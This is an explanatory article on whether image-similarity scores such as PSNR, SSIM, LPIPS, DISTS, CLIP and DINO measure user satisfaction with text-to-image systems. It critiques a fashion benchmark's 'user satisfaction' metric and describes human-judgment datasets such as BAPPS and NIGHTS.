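# Image similarity as a measure of user satisfaction with text-to-image systems

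## Why image similarity is used to measure user satisfaction

A text-to-image system is a model, together with its interface, that turns a written prompt into an image. Researchers who build or compare such systems want to know whether people get the pictures they wanted. One way to estimate this is to compute how closely the system's output resembles a target image, which is either the picture a user wants or one that an experimenter has asked the user to reproduce. Researchers use the resulting similarity score as a proxy for user satisfaction because it is easier to measure than satisfaction itself.

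Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Customized Fashion Design with Image-into-Prompt Benchmark and Dataset from LMM*, are unusually open about using image similarity as a measure of user satisfaction. Their dataset, FashionEdit, starts from photographs of clothed people, each with a written description. Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, drafts an image from the description alone. GPT-4.1-mini then lists the three main differences between the draft and the photograph, and edits the draft over three rounds. The editing requests are text alone in one condition and text with a crop of the original photograph in the other. The photograph is always the target, and the researchers measure each result's similarity to it using CLIP, a neural network that encodes images and text. They report the average similarity as "generation similarity" and the share of outputs with a similarity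 above 90% as "user satisfaction".

After three rounds, that share is 15.1% of the 1,000 validation images with text requests and 35.4% with crops. The average similarity differs much less, at 85.60 with text and 87.91 with crops. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Between the first and third rounds of text-only editing, average similarity fell from 85.77 to 85.60 while the share, labelled "user satisfaction", rose from 13.6% to 15.1%. No users took part, nobody had wanted any of the target outfits, and the crops that raised the score were cut from the target photographs themselves.

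Still, the reasoning behind the number is more respectable than this use of it, and it takes a little background to set out.

### Prompts, seeds and embeddings

Text-to-image systems are now ordinary consumer products. People create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models into diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step; autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece; and hybrids of the two. Many accept pictures as well as words. A reference image is a picture that the user supplies as input, such as a photo to edit or a person to include. Evaluators normally hide the target image from the system, but the crops in FashionEdit are reference images cut from the target, so the system sees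 parts of it.

A prompt only partly determines what an image will look like. In a diffusion model, a number called the seed fixes the starting noise, and the same prompt with another seed can produce quite a different picture. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, the starting noise strongly influenced colour palette, pose and composition, whatever the prompt was about. A user who wants a particular picture almost never knows which seed would help produce it. Two images from the same prompt can therefore differ greatly in how close they come to the picture the user wants.

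To compare two images, a program can go through them pixel by pixel, or it can compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, of fixed length, by which a neural network represents an image. If $e_x$ is the embedding of the output and $e_g$ that of the target, the usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x_g, x) = \frac{e_g \cdot e_x}{\|e_g\|\,\|e_x\|}.$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) gives this formula, with CLIP as the network, as a metric for benchmarks that include the "desired output". The FashionEdit percentages are the same quantity multiplied by 100.

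### Why researchers do not simply ask

Satisfaction is hard to observe because it depends on needs and expectations in the user's head. ISO's usability standard, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines it as the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses "meet the user's needs and expectations". An older paper from consumer research, *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), models satisfaction as a function of what people expected and how far the outcome departed from it. Under this model, the same image can please a user who expected little and disappoint another who expected a lot. Users may also be unable to state their goals, which Vafa, Bentley and colleagues describe as "often latent or difficult to articulate" in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025).

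Human ratings are also expensive to collect. Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, in *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, call large crowd studies of image quality a "high-effort endeavor". *TerraVis* (2026) reports 13,500 crowd ratings at about $0.08 each, or roughly $1,080 in total. For *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), 15 experts worked in a controlled laboratory at about $10 an hour, each rating no more than 30 images a day, for a total of about $15,000. Each new version of a model produces new images that people also have to rate.

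Money is probably the weaker of the two reasons. At eight cents a rating, a modest laboratory can afford thousands, but at that price it cannot buy the opinion of the person who wanted the picture. *KnowVis* (2026) includes a human rating of "overall satisfaction", but three trained annotators supply it for each image, following a five-point rubric. They agree fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is good evidence that they apply the rubric consistently, but not that the user, whom they never met, was satisfied.

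A target image shows what the user wants, so someone other than the user can judge how closely an output matches it. A program can also make this comparison, at almost no cost and as often as needed.

### Four kinds of automatic score

Similarity to a target is only one of the measures that researchers compute for generated images. Sundaram, in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Models*, groups the automatic scores by their inputs. In the table, $x$ is the output, $x_g$ the target image and $p$ the prompt.

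| What the score compares | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One image alone | $s(x)$ | A predictor of how attractive people will find the image |
| An image with another image | $s(x_g, x)$ | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of output and target |
| An image with its prompt | $s(p, x)$ | CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity between the embeddings of prompt and image |
| A set of images with another set | $s(X, Y)$ | Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the spread of embeddings in generated and real images |

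Measuring user satisfaction by image similarity relies on metrics that compare one image with another. Metrics that score a single image on its own don't measure whether it matches what the user asked for. Metrics that compare sets of images describe a model's output as a whole, so they can't show whether a particular person got a particular picture.

Comparing an image with its prompt seems more promising, and it is the natural choice when no target image exists, but prompts leave out details. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a "white blazer" without mentioning the collar. A blazer with the wrong collar still matches that prompt, whereas comparing it with a picture of the blazer the customer had in mind might reveal the mistake.

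The drawback of measuring image similarity is that it requires a target image. Hartwig and colleagues' classification of text-to-image metrics has categories for single images, sets of images, and images paired with text, but none for comparing an output with a particular target. This omission is sensible, because users ordinarily have no target image. If they already had exactly the right image, they would often have little reason to generate it. Evaluators therefore have to supply a target, either by taking a photograph from a dataset, as Li and colleagues do, or by showing people an image and asking them to reproduce it.

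Papers name and classify these measures inconsistently. *Instruction-based Image Editing* uses "CLIP Target Similarity" for a comparison between an edited image and a target *text*. Sundaram lists PickScore and ImageReward among the scores that assess an image alone, while Hartwig and colleagues group them with the text-image scores, which is more accurate because both take the prompt as an input. Both are preference models, trained on human choices to predict which image people will prefer rather than to measure similarity.

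### Similarity, preference and satisfaction

Suppose a woman wants a birthday card for her father, with a picture of the red rowing boat he used to own. She imagines it pulled up on a beach, seen from the front, with its name, *Marta*, on the bow. The system gives her two pictures. The first matches what she imagined, except that the lettering reads "Matra". The second shows the boat afloat and from behind, with no name in view.

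The first picture is more similar to her target, as anyone who knew the target could see. But she would choose the second, because her father would notice the misspelling in the first before anything else. Her preference only compares the two pictures, and she would have one even if both were useless to her. It doesn't establish whether she is satisfied with the picture she chooses. If she really wanted the name, she may still not send the second picture, though she may be quite content with it if the card has to go out tonight.

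Vafa and colleagues ask annotators to rate separately how similar an output is to a goal image and how satisfied they would be with that output if they had been trying to produce the goal image. The annotators did not write the prompts, so they are imagining their satisfaction. The ISO standard uses a different term, effectiveness, for the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Closeness to a target image appears to measure effectiveness, so using it to measure satisfaction needs further justification.

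### The ideal-point reward and its four assumptions

The argument for using image similarity comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs's model of choice. In this model, options lie in a space with a distance, each person has an ideal point in that space, and the person prefers whichever of two options is nearer to it (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024, *PAL*). Each feature therefore has an ideal level, and too much can be as undesirable as too little (*As you like it*, 2018), unlike in models where more of a good feature is always better. This seems right for pictures, since a user who wants a dusky scene does not want it as dark as possible.

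Vafa and colleagues apply the model to generated images by writing the user's reward as

$$r(x) = -d(x_g, x),$$

where $x_g$ is the target image and $d$ is the distance between two images *as people judge it*, with $d(x,x)=0$. The best possible reward is zero, and the user gets it from an exact copy of the target. To turn this into an automatic measure, a researcher replaces the human distance $d$ with a computed score $s$, and then usually averages $s$ over many cases.

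*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2024) separates a broad background concept from the precise version researchers adopt, the instrument that measures that version, and the resulting measurements. In FashionEdit, the background concept is satisfaction, the precise version is closeness to the photograph, the instrument is CLIP similarity with a cut-off at 90%, and 35.4% is a measurement. One can object to this figure on the grounds that satisfaction is not closeness to a target, or that CLIP similarity measures closeness poorly. The practice depends on two assumptions to meet these objections.

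Using image similarity to measure satisfaction assumes that the user has a target that an image can express, because the formula needs a target image $x_g$ to compare with the output. Someone who wants "something cheerful for the kitchen" could be happy with thousands of very different pictures, no single one of which is the target. The target can also change during the interaction. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) describes a user who wants an image of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture with less background blur changes the output but not the target. However, interaction can also clarify, reframe or transform what counts as success, which leaves a target fixed at the start out of date by the end.

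*Satisfaction falls as the perceived distance from the target grows.* In symbols, satisfaction is $f(d(x_g, x))$ for some decreasing function $f$. The function need not be linear, since a user may accept small differences and reject everything beyond a certain point. The assumption excludes cases like the rowing boat, where the user prefers the picture farther from the target.

*The computed score must order images as people do.* For a target image $x_g$, $s(x_g, x)$ must be greater than $s(x_g, x')$ exactly when people judge $x$ to be more similar to the target than $x'$. Chen and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that images can be represented in some vector space, but a strong one that a ready-made distance in that space matches human judgments of similarity. Their method therefore learns a transformation of the embeddings from people's choices. *CLPIPS* (2026) similarly adjusts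 an existing score to fit human similarity rankings. It cites earlier work in which off-the-shelf scores agreed only moderately with human judgment when people refined prompts towards a target image.

Given these three assumptions, a higher score means a smaller perceived distance, and a smaller distance means a more satisfied user. This conclusion applies only to one user and one target at a time. It is enough to pick the best of five attempts at the same picture, but not to show that one system satisfies people more than another. That comparison relies on an average across cases, and ranking the images within each case does not determine how to combine the cases.

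*Score differences mean the same across targets, users and models.* Suppose that in case $i$, a particular user with a particular target, satisfaction is $a_i + b_i s_i$, with $b_i$ positive. If systems A and B face the same $n$ cases, the difference in their average satisfaction is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(s_i^{A} - s_i^{B}).$$

The constants $a_i$ cancel, provided they do not depend on the system. They would depend on it if, for example, one model's rendering style raised the score without raising satisfaction. The slopes $b_i$ do not cancel, so unless they are equal, a system can have the higher average score by gaining a little in many cases where users hardly care, even if it loses in the few where they care a great deal. The same gain of 0.02 might come from the collar in one photograph and from the wall behind the person in another.

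Counting scores above a threshold, as FashionEdit does, requires a different kind of comparability. The same threshold has to separate satisfied from dissatisfied users for every outfit and every customer. Li and colleagues don't explain why they set it at 90%.

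## Low-level similarity: pixels, structure and local patches

Whether a computed score ranks images as people do depends on what it compares. The oldest scores measure low-level agreement, meaning how closely pixels, colours, edges and textures match at corresponding places in two images. Two photographs of the same dog in the same chair can have little low-level agreement if the photographer stepped to the left between shots, though people would still call them alike.

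Engineers designed most of these scores to estimate how bad a copy of a picture looks compared with the original after compression, noise or blur has degraded it. Researchers now also apply the scores to pictures that are not copies of anything. *CLPIPS*, for instance, builds on such a score to judge people's attempts to reproduce a target image.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

The simplest comparison subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel. If the target $x_g$ and the output $x$ each have $N$ pixel values, the mean squared error is

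$$\mathrm{MSE}(x_g, x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{g,i} - x_i)^2.$$

A lower error means a closer match. Researchers often convert it into the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is closer:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and $L$ is the range of possible pixel values, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image and 1 if values run from 0 to 1. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that PSNR adds no information beyond MSE when all the images have the same range. They attribute the popularity of squared error to convenience and habit. It takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel, has no settings to choose, suits optimisation, and lets researchers compare their results with everyone else's.

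Suppose the target is a row of four pixels, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One output, 1, 0, 1, 0, has the same stripes shifted by one pixel. Every pixel is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1 and the PSNR is 0 dB, the worst possible. Another output is flat grey, with every pixel at 0.5. Each is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25 and the PSNR is about 6 dB. The grey image scores better, even though someone who wanted stripes would surely choose the shifted stripes.

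Squared pixel error favours blur whenever a program can predict what to draw but not exactly where. If the target is black and white stripes, with pixel values of 0 and 1, and either colour is equally likely to come first, a program that draws stripes will get every pixel right half the time and every pixel wrong the other half, for an average error of 0.5. Uniform grey has an error of 0.25 every time. Averaging over the possible positions therefore gives a lower error, and in a photograph that average looks like blur. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang et al., 2018) gives blur as the well-known example of a change that looks large to people but barely affects pixel error.

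Wang and Bovik trace such failures to four assumptions implicit in the formula. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the error unchanged, so the formula does not account for how pixels relate to their neighbours. Nor does it account for how the errors relate to the original image, or whether each error is positive or negative. In one demonstration, adding a constant to every pixel makes a photograph slightly brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting the same constant covers it in noise, and the squared error is 400 in both cases.

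The remaining assumption is that all pixels matter equally. If misspelt lettering covers a thousandth of a picture, and every pixel there is as wrong as it can be, the mean squared error is only 0.001 and the PSNR is a fairly good 30 dB.

### SSIM: luminance, contrast and structure

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) as a remedy. They reasoned that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of objects, which does not depend on lighting. A score should therefore separate changes in brightness and contrast from changes in pattern.

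SSIM compares small windows taken from the same place in both images. Let $\mu_g$ and $\mu_x$ be the average brightness of the target's window and the output's, $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_x$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{gx}$ the covariance, which is positive when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The three terms are

$$l = \frac{2\mu_g\mu_x + C_1}{\mu_g^2+\mu_x^2+C_1},\qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_g\sigma_x + C_2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_x^2+C_2},\qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{gx}+C_3}{\sigma_g\sigma_x+C_3}.$$

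The luminance term $l$ equals 1 when the windows are equally bright, and the contrast term $c$ equals 1 when their pixel values vary equally. The structure term $s$ is almost exactly the correlation between the two windows. The constants keep the fractions stable when a denominator is near zero; the usual values are $C_1=(0.01L)^2$, $C_2=(0.03L)^2$ and $C_3=C_2/2$. SSIM multiplies the three terms at each position of an 11-by-11 window sliding across the image, then averages the results. Identical images score 1, and the score can fall almost to −1.

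SSIM works much better than pixel error on degraded copies. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, keeping the squared error of each copy at about 210. The brightened copy scored 0.99 on SSIM, the blurred one 0.71 and the heavily compressed one 0.69, which matches how good they look. They also collected quality ratings for 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, and SSIM predicted these ratings better than PSNR and two other models on every criterion they used. Both kinds of compression in that test, JPEG and JPEG2000, leave everything in the image in the same position.

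SSIM also scores the blank grey image above the shifted stripes. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) calculates that a fine black-and-white checkerboard scores 0.0036 against flat grey and −0.9964 against the same checkerboard with black and white swapped. The stripes have the same averages, variances and covariances, so they get the same scores. Flat grey has no contrast, which brings the contrast term close to zero. The shifted stripes match the originals in brightness and contrast, but every light pixel lines up with a dark one, so the correlation is negative and the structure score is the lowest the formula allows.

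The same paper shows that SSIM can misjudge dark and coloured images. Pure black and a grey two steps lighter, out of 255, are nearly impossible to tell apart, yet the luminance formula gives them a similarity of about 0.62. People usually convert colour images to grey before applying SSIM, and the paper shows pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99 this way. A green boat could therefore score highly as an attempt at a red boat of the same brightness.

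Wang and Bovik themselves list sensitivity to small movements as a drawback of SSIM. When they shifted a portrait of Einstein slightly to one side, its SSIM fell to about 0.40, below the 0.64 of a blurred copy. CW-SSIM, a variant that compares wavelet coefficients, reverses that order, with 0.93 for the shifted portrait and 0.60 for the blurred one. It does so by checking whether the phases of neighbouring coefficients have all changed by the same amount, as they do when a pattern moves without changing shape.

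### Perceptual hashing

A perceptual hash reduces an image to a short string of bits, so that a program can search millions of pictures for copies of one. *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) describes the average hash, which shrinks the image to 8 by 8 pixels, converts it to grey, and writes a 1 for each pixel brighter than the mean and a 0 for the rest, giving 64 bits. According to *Needle In A Haystack, Fast* (2022), pHash instead computes its bits from the lowest frequencies of the image's discrete cosine transform, and dHash uses the differences between adjacent pixels.

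The program compares two images by their Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between their hashes. Unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, as expected by chance, while an image and a lightly modified copy should differ in few or none. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) uses both expectations as tests of a good hash. Facebook's PDQ hash has 256 bits, so two random images differ in about 128. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) reports that PDQ's developers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match.

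*Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (2022) describes such hashes as a "stand-in for human evaluation" of similarity, and uses them to check whether a search engine has returned the same image that someone uploaded. They are well suited to that yes-or-no question but much less useful for ranking attempts at a target, because each bit belongs to a fixed position. If the four striped pixels were part of the shrunken image, their bits in the average hash would be 0101 for the target, 1010 for the shifted stripes and 0000 for flat grey. The shifted stripes differ from the target in all four bits and the grey in only two, so the hash ranks the grey as closer.

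### LPIPS: comparing features instead of pixels

Zhang and colleagues replaced pixels with the internal activity of a neural network. Their score, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity or LPIPS, is a distance, so lower means closer. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass both images through a network that someone has already trained for another purpose, usually recognising objects. At each of several layers, the network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at every position. Each number, or channel, measures how strongly some pattern is present there, such as an edge at a certain angle.
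2. Rescale the list at each position to length 1. This removes the overall strength of the response and keeps the mixture of patterns.
3. Subtract the output's list from the target's list *at the same position*, multiply each channel by a learned weight, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, and add the layers together.

In symbols, with $\hat{g}^{\,l}_p$ and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_p$ for the rescaled lists of the target and the output at position $p$ of layer $l$, $P_l$ for the number of positions in that layer, and $w_l$ for the weights,

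$$d(x_g,x)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p=1}^{P_l}\left\| w_l\odot\left(\hat{g}^{\,l}_p-\hat{y}^{\,l}_p\right)\right\|_2^2 .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means channel-by-channel multiplication. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes LPIPS more briefly as a weighted mean squared error between normalised feature maps, which makes it clear that LPIPS derives from pixel error. If all the weights are 1, this is equivalent to computing a cosine distance at every position, whereas the CLIP similarity in FashionEdit uses a single cosine for the whole image.

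The weights are learned from human choices about which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. A small extra network predicts each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The version built on AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, has 1,152 weights, none of them negative. Training reduced about 80% of the weights in the earliest layer to zero, but only 28% in the deepest, so the more complex patterns evidently predicted people's choices better than the simplest ones.

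### The judgments behind LPIPS

The choices come from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity (BAPPS) dataset, which Zhang and colleagues collected. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the original. They made about 484,000 choices, each taking about three seconds.

The distortions included changes of lightness, colour and contrast, several kinds of noise, blur, small shifts and warps, and JPEG compression, applied alone or two in sequence. The researchers also trained 96 neural networks on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour, and used the flaws in their output as further distortions. A separate part of the test data came from working systems that enlarge images, sharpen blurred video, insert frames between existing ones or colour black-and-white pictures.

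For each test example, five people made the choice. A score earns credit for every person it agrees with, so if four of the five chose the left patch, a score that also favours it gets 80%. Guessing would earn 50%. These are the average results from 2018:

| Which patch is closer, according to | Artificial distortions | Output of working systems | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
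| Squared pixel error | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet features, all weights equal | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |

SSIM did no better than plain pixel error here, although it had beaten PSNR on compressed photographs. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM's designers did not intend it for images with geometric distortions. Most of the improvement in LPIPS came from using network features; the learned weights added less than a percentage point overall, and only 0.3 points on the output of working systems. A metric can exceed the figure for another person. When people split four to one, a metric that always matches the majority scores 80%, while a person drawn from the same crowd would agree with the others only 68% of the time.

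Zhang and colleagues chose tiny patches partly to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing people. That suited their purpose, but it limits what we can conclude about text-to-image systems from the agreement figures. Nobody in the study compared two whole pictures, and both options in every question came from the same original.

### DISTS and resampled texture

Two photographs of the same lawn can look alike even though few blades of grass line up. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows a patch of grass next to a compressed copy of it and a fresh sample of the same grass. People rated the fresh sample higher, but PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all gave the compressed copy the better score.

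Ding and colleagues' own score, Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), is a distance that also uses network features. For each feature map, a texture term compares the two images' averages over the whole map, regardless of where features occur, using the same form as SSIM's luminance term. A structure term compares the maps position by position through their covariance. DISTS is 1 minus a weighted sum of these terms. The weights were chosen both to fit human quality ratings and to give small distances between patches cut from the same texture.

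Ding and colleagues then asked ten people to rank 15 versions of each of ten textures by similarity to the original. The versions included damaged copies, synthetic imitations and fresh samples. The rank correlation with people's order was 0.91 for DISTS, 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. They had designed both DISTS and the test around texture, so the large gap is not surprising, but it does show how badly position-by-position scores handle material that people regard as interchangeable.

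### Why separately generated images break the assumption

All these scores, apart from the texture term in DISTS, assume that the same place in both images shows the same thing. Wang and colleagues state this when they define SSIM for two signals "which have been aligned with each other". The assumption holds automatically when one image is a compressed or noisy copy of the other.

Shifting images by a few pixels can change which one a low-level metric scores as closer to the original. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of 256-pixel images, some of them shifted sideways. People called the images the same in 80.7% of cases after a one-pixel shift and 34.7% after a three-pixel shift, even though they knew to look for shifts. The researchers then took BAPPS examples, moved both distorted patches sideways relative to the original,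 and counted how often this reversed which patch a metric scored as closer. At 256 pixels, a three-pixel shift reversed 10.8% of the rankings for squared error, 13.7% for SSIM, 3.8% for LPIPS and 4.0% for DISTS. At 64 pixels, where the same shift is proportionally four times as large, the figures rose to 28.8%, 32.7%, 9.7% and 10.1%. People may well notice a three-pixel shift, but they have little reason to change which patch they consider closer, since both have moved equally.

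Ding and colleagues tried a larger movement, 5% of the image, and assumed, plausibly, that people's quality ratings would stay the same. SSIM's rank correlation with those ratings fell from 0.95 on the aligned images to 0.17. The correlation for LPIPS fell from 0.93 to 0.81, and for DISTS it hardly changed, at 0.95. *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) similarly found PSNR and SSIM unreliable for generated faces unless the output lined up with the photograph pixel for pixel.

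A text-to-image system produces far larger differences. Suppose the target shows a rowing boat on the left of a beach, and the system, starting from different random noise, puts a very similar boat in the middle. A position-by-position score compares the target's hull with sand, and its sand with the new hull. The pebbles, waves and clouds differ too, so sliding one picture over the other cannot line them up. Mostly, only broad areas of similar colour still match, such as the sky. An empty beach could easily score higher than the beach with the boat in the wrong place, for the same reason that grey scored higher than the shifted stripes.

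LPIPS reduces the problem because values in its deeper layers summarise larger regions, but a boat that has moved a third of the way across the picture is still outside those regions. The texture term in DISTS has the opposite weakness, as it would barely change if the picture were cut into large tiles and rearranged, though the user might care a lot about the arrangement.

For a user with a target image, low-level scores are therefore more informative when they are high than when they are low. If PSNR is very high, the output is nearly a copy of the target, and the user probably has the right picture apart from small details. If PSNR is low, the output may be useless, or it may be just what the user wanted from a slightly different angle. Most attempts to reproduce a target with words alone fall in this low range, where the score is least informative. Hartwig and colleagues treat SSIM and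 PSNR as established measures for conventionally rendered images, but hold that text-to-image output needs other ones.

### Uses that keep positions fixed

Some image generation tasks keep everything in place. When a user asks a system to change the colour of a jacket in a photograph, the rest of the photograph should stay the same, and squared error or PSNR over the area outside the jacket measures how much it changed. SSIM can show whether fine detail there has been preserved or blurred. LPIPS is better suited to judging how visible the remaining differences are, at least when the edit has not moved anything. A perceptual hash can show whether a supposedly new image is nearly a duplicate of an existing one.

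DISTS is useful when the user cares more about a material than a layout. A user who asks for herringbone tweed does not mind where each zigzag falls, so a score that depends on the zigzags' exact positions would underrate a good image.

Compression, the original application, still relies on these measures. In *ML-CLIPSim*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS as highly successful when people view the compressed images, but as the measures to improve on when machines do.

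## Semantic similarity: whole-image embeddings and DreamSim

Comparing whole-image embeddings avoids the problem caused by moving the boat across the beach. No entry in an embedding vector corresponds to a particular pixel, so the vector can stay nearly the same even when everything in the picture moves.

Researchers mostly use these vectors to measure semantic agreement, which is a match in what two images depict, even if their pixels differ. Mid-level agreement, between semantic and low-level agreement, is a match in layout, pose, shape and number of objects. A picture of a dog sitting and one of the same dog lying down agree semantically but differ in pose. How much each kind of difference lowers a similarity score depends on what the network learned to do.

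### CLIP: matching images to captions

CLIP, the network behind the FashionEdit scores, learned from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them, and trained an image network and a text network together:

1. The image network turns each image into a vector, and the text network turns each caption into a vector of the same length.
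2. The program rescales every vector to length 1.
3. In a batch of 32,768 images and their captions, it computes the cosine between every image and every caption.
4. Training raises the cosine for the true pairs and lowers it for the billion or so false ones.

To measure image similarity, researchers discard CLIP's text network and compare the vectors of two images. CLIP is not trained to compare images with each other. Two images have similar vectors because similar captions would suit them.

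A difference between images therefore affects the training only if it helps the model pick out the right caption. Captions usually name the main object, often the setting, and sometimes the colour. They rarely mention which way a boat's bow points. The model also only has to distinguish the right caption from the others in its batch, so recognising a rowing boat may be enough if no other caption mentions one. *DreamBooth* (2022), which presents a way to teach a text-to-image model to draw a particular object or pet, gives the example of two different yellow clocks. Their descriptions would be almost the same, so CLIP's training does little to separate them.

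### DINO: matching crops of one photograph

Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained DINO on photographs without captions or labels (*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, 2021). DINO is usually a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each. One extra token combines information from all the patches and serves as the vector for the whole image.

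The training uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. A program takes two large crops and several small ones from each photograph, and randomly alters their colours, blurs them or inverts their brightest tones. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all of them. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so nobody has to label the photographs. Caron and colleagues centre and sharpen the teacher's outputs to prevent both networks from meeting this objective by giving the same output for every photograph.

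DINO's vector should change little when the framing or colours change, because DINO is trained to ignore such changes. CLIP is also trained on cropped images, but their colours aren't altered, and captions containing words such as "red" train it to keep colour information. DINO is trained without captions, so it doesn't learn to group two yellow clocks together because they share a description, and it can preserve details that people seldom write down.

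*DreamBooth* compares DINO and CLIP scores on generated pictures of particular subjects. Each score is an average over pairs of a real photograph and a generated picture. With Stable Diffusion as the underlying model, DreamBooth's pictures averaged 0.668 on DINO and 0.803 on CLIP, and those of a rival method, Textual Inversion, averaged 0.569 and 0.780. People judged that DreamBooth reproduced the subject better in 68% of comparisons and that Textual Inversion did in 22%. DINO's larger gap between the methods is not directly comparable with CLIP's because the two scores have different ranges. The scores' correlations with people's preferences are more informative, and both were low, at 0.32 for DINO and 0.27 for CLIP.

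*Diffu-LoRA* (2026) still reports both scores for this task, but warns that a model could score highly by reproducing the reference photographs and ignoring the prompt. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) notes that a matching background or style can raise either score even when the subject is wrong. These problems are serious for someone who wants to see a particular dog in a new place, but matter less for a user with a target image, who wants a copy and may care about the background too.

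### Cosine similarity and the weight of each difference

CLIP and DINO scores are both cosine similarities. If $u$ and $v$ are the vectors after rescaling to length 1, the cosine is just $u \cdot v$, and the straight-line distance between them follows from it:

$$\cos\theta = u\cdot v,\qquad d = \|u-v\| = \sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v} = \sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}.$$

A higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so the two measures rank images in the same order, but they space them differently. The distance grows by 0.14 when the cosine falls from 1 to 0.99, but by only 0.01 when it falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

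Real embeddings have hundreds of axes, and there may be no name for what any one of them measures. Suppose an embedding had just three, for subject, setting and colour. The target, a red rowing boat on a beach, is at (3, 1, 1). Of two candidate images, one has the wrong colour and the other has the wrong subject and setting.

| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine with target | Distance | Cosine if colour counts double |
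|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rowing boat on the beach | (3, 1, −1) | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 | 0.60 | 6/14 ≈ 0.43 |
| Red bicycle in a street | (1, 3, 1) | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 | 0.85 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 |

The blue boat is clearly closer than the bicycle by the ordinary cosine. The woman making a card for her father might agree, if she would accept a blue boat. But someone who needs something red for a magazine cover would choose the bicycle. Multiplying the colour coordinate of all three images by 2, as in the last column, reverses the order, as would any multiplier above $\sqrt{2}$.

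No single weighting is right for both people, but ordinary cosine similarity applies to every user the same weighting that training happened to produce.

### NIGHTS: 20,000 unanimous judgments

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, aimed to adjust these vectors using human judgments of similarity. They needed images that differed in more than blur or noise but still had something in common, so they generated them with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each prompt was "An image of a" followed by a category, such as a flower, a dish or a kind of room. They made 100,000 triplets, each containing a reference image and two variations, all from the same prompt, so the three images show the same kind of thing but may differ in pose, viewpoint, shape, colour or number.

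Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which variation was more similar to the reference. Each session mixed 50 real questions with 10 checks, in which one option was the reference image itself. About a fifth of the workers failed at least one check, and Fu and colleagues discarded all of those workers' answers.

The researchers wanted judgments that people make instinctively and agree on. They ran ten rounds of voting and, after each, dropped every triplet on which people had disagreed. The second round alone removed almost 19,000. The final dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets. Each has at least six votes (seven on average), all for the same variation. The votes cost about $4,780.

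As a check, Fu and colleagues showed other workers images for half a second each and asked whether pairs of them were identical. The scores that best predicted people's choices in the first task also tended to do best in this one. This suggests that those choices did not depend only on how the question was asked.

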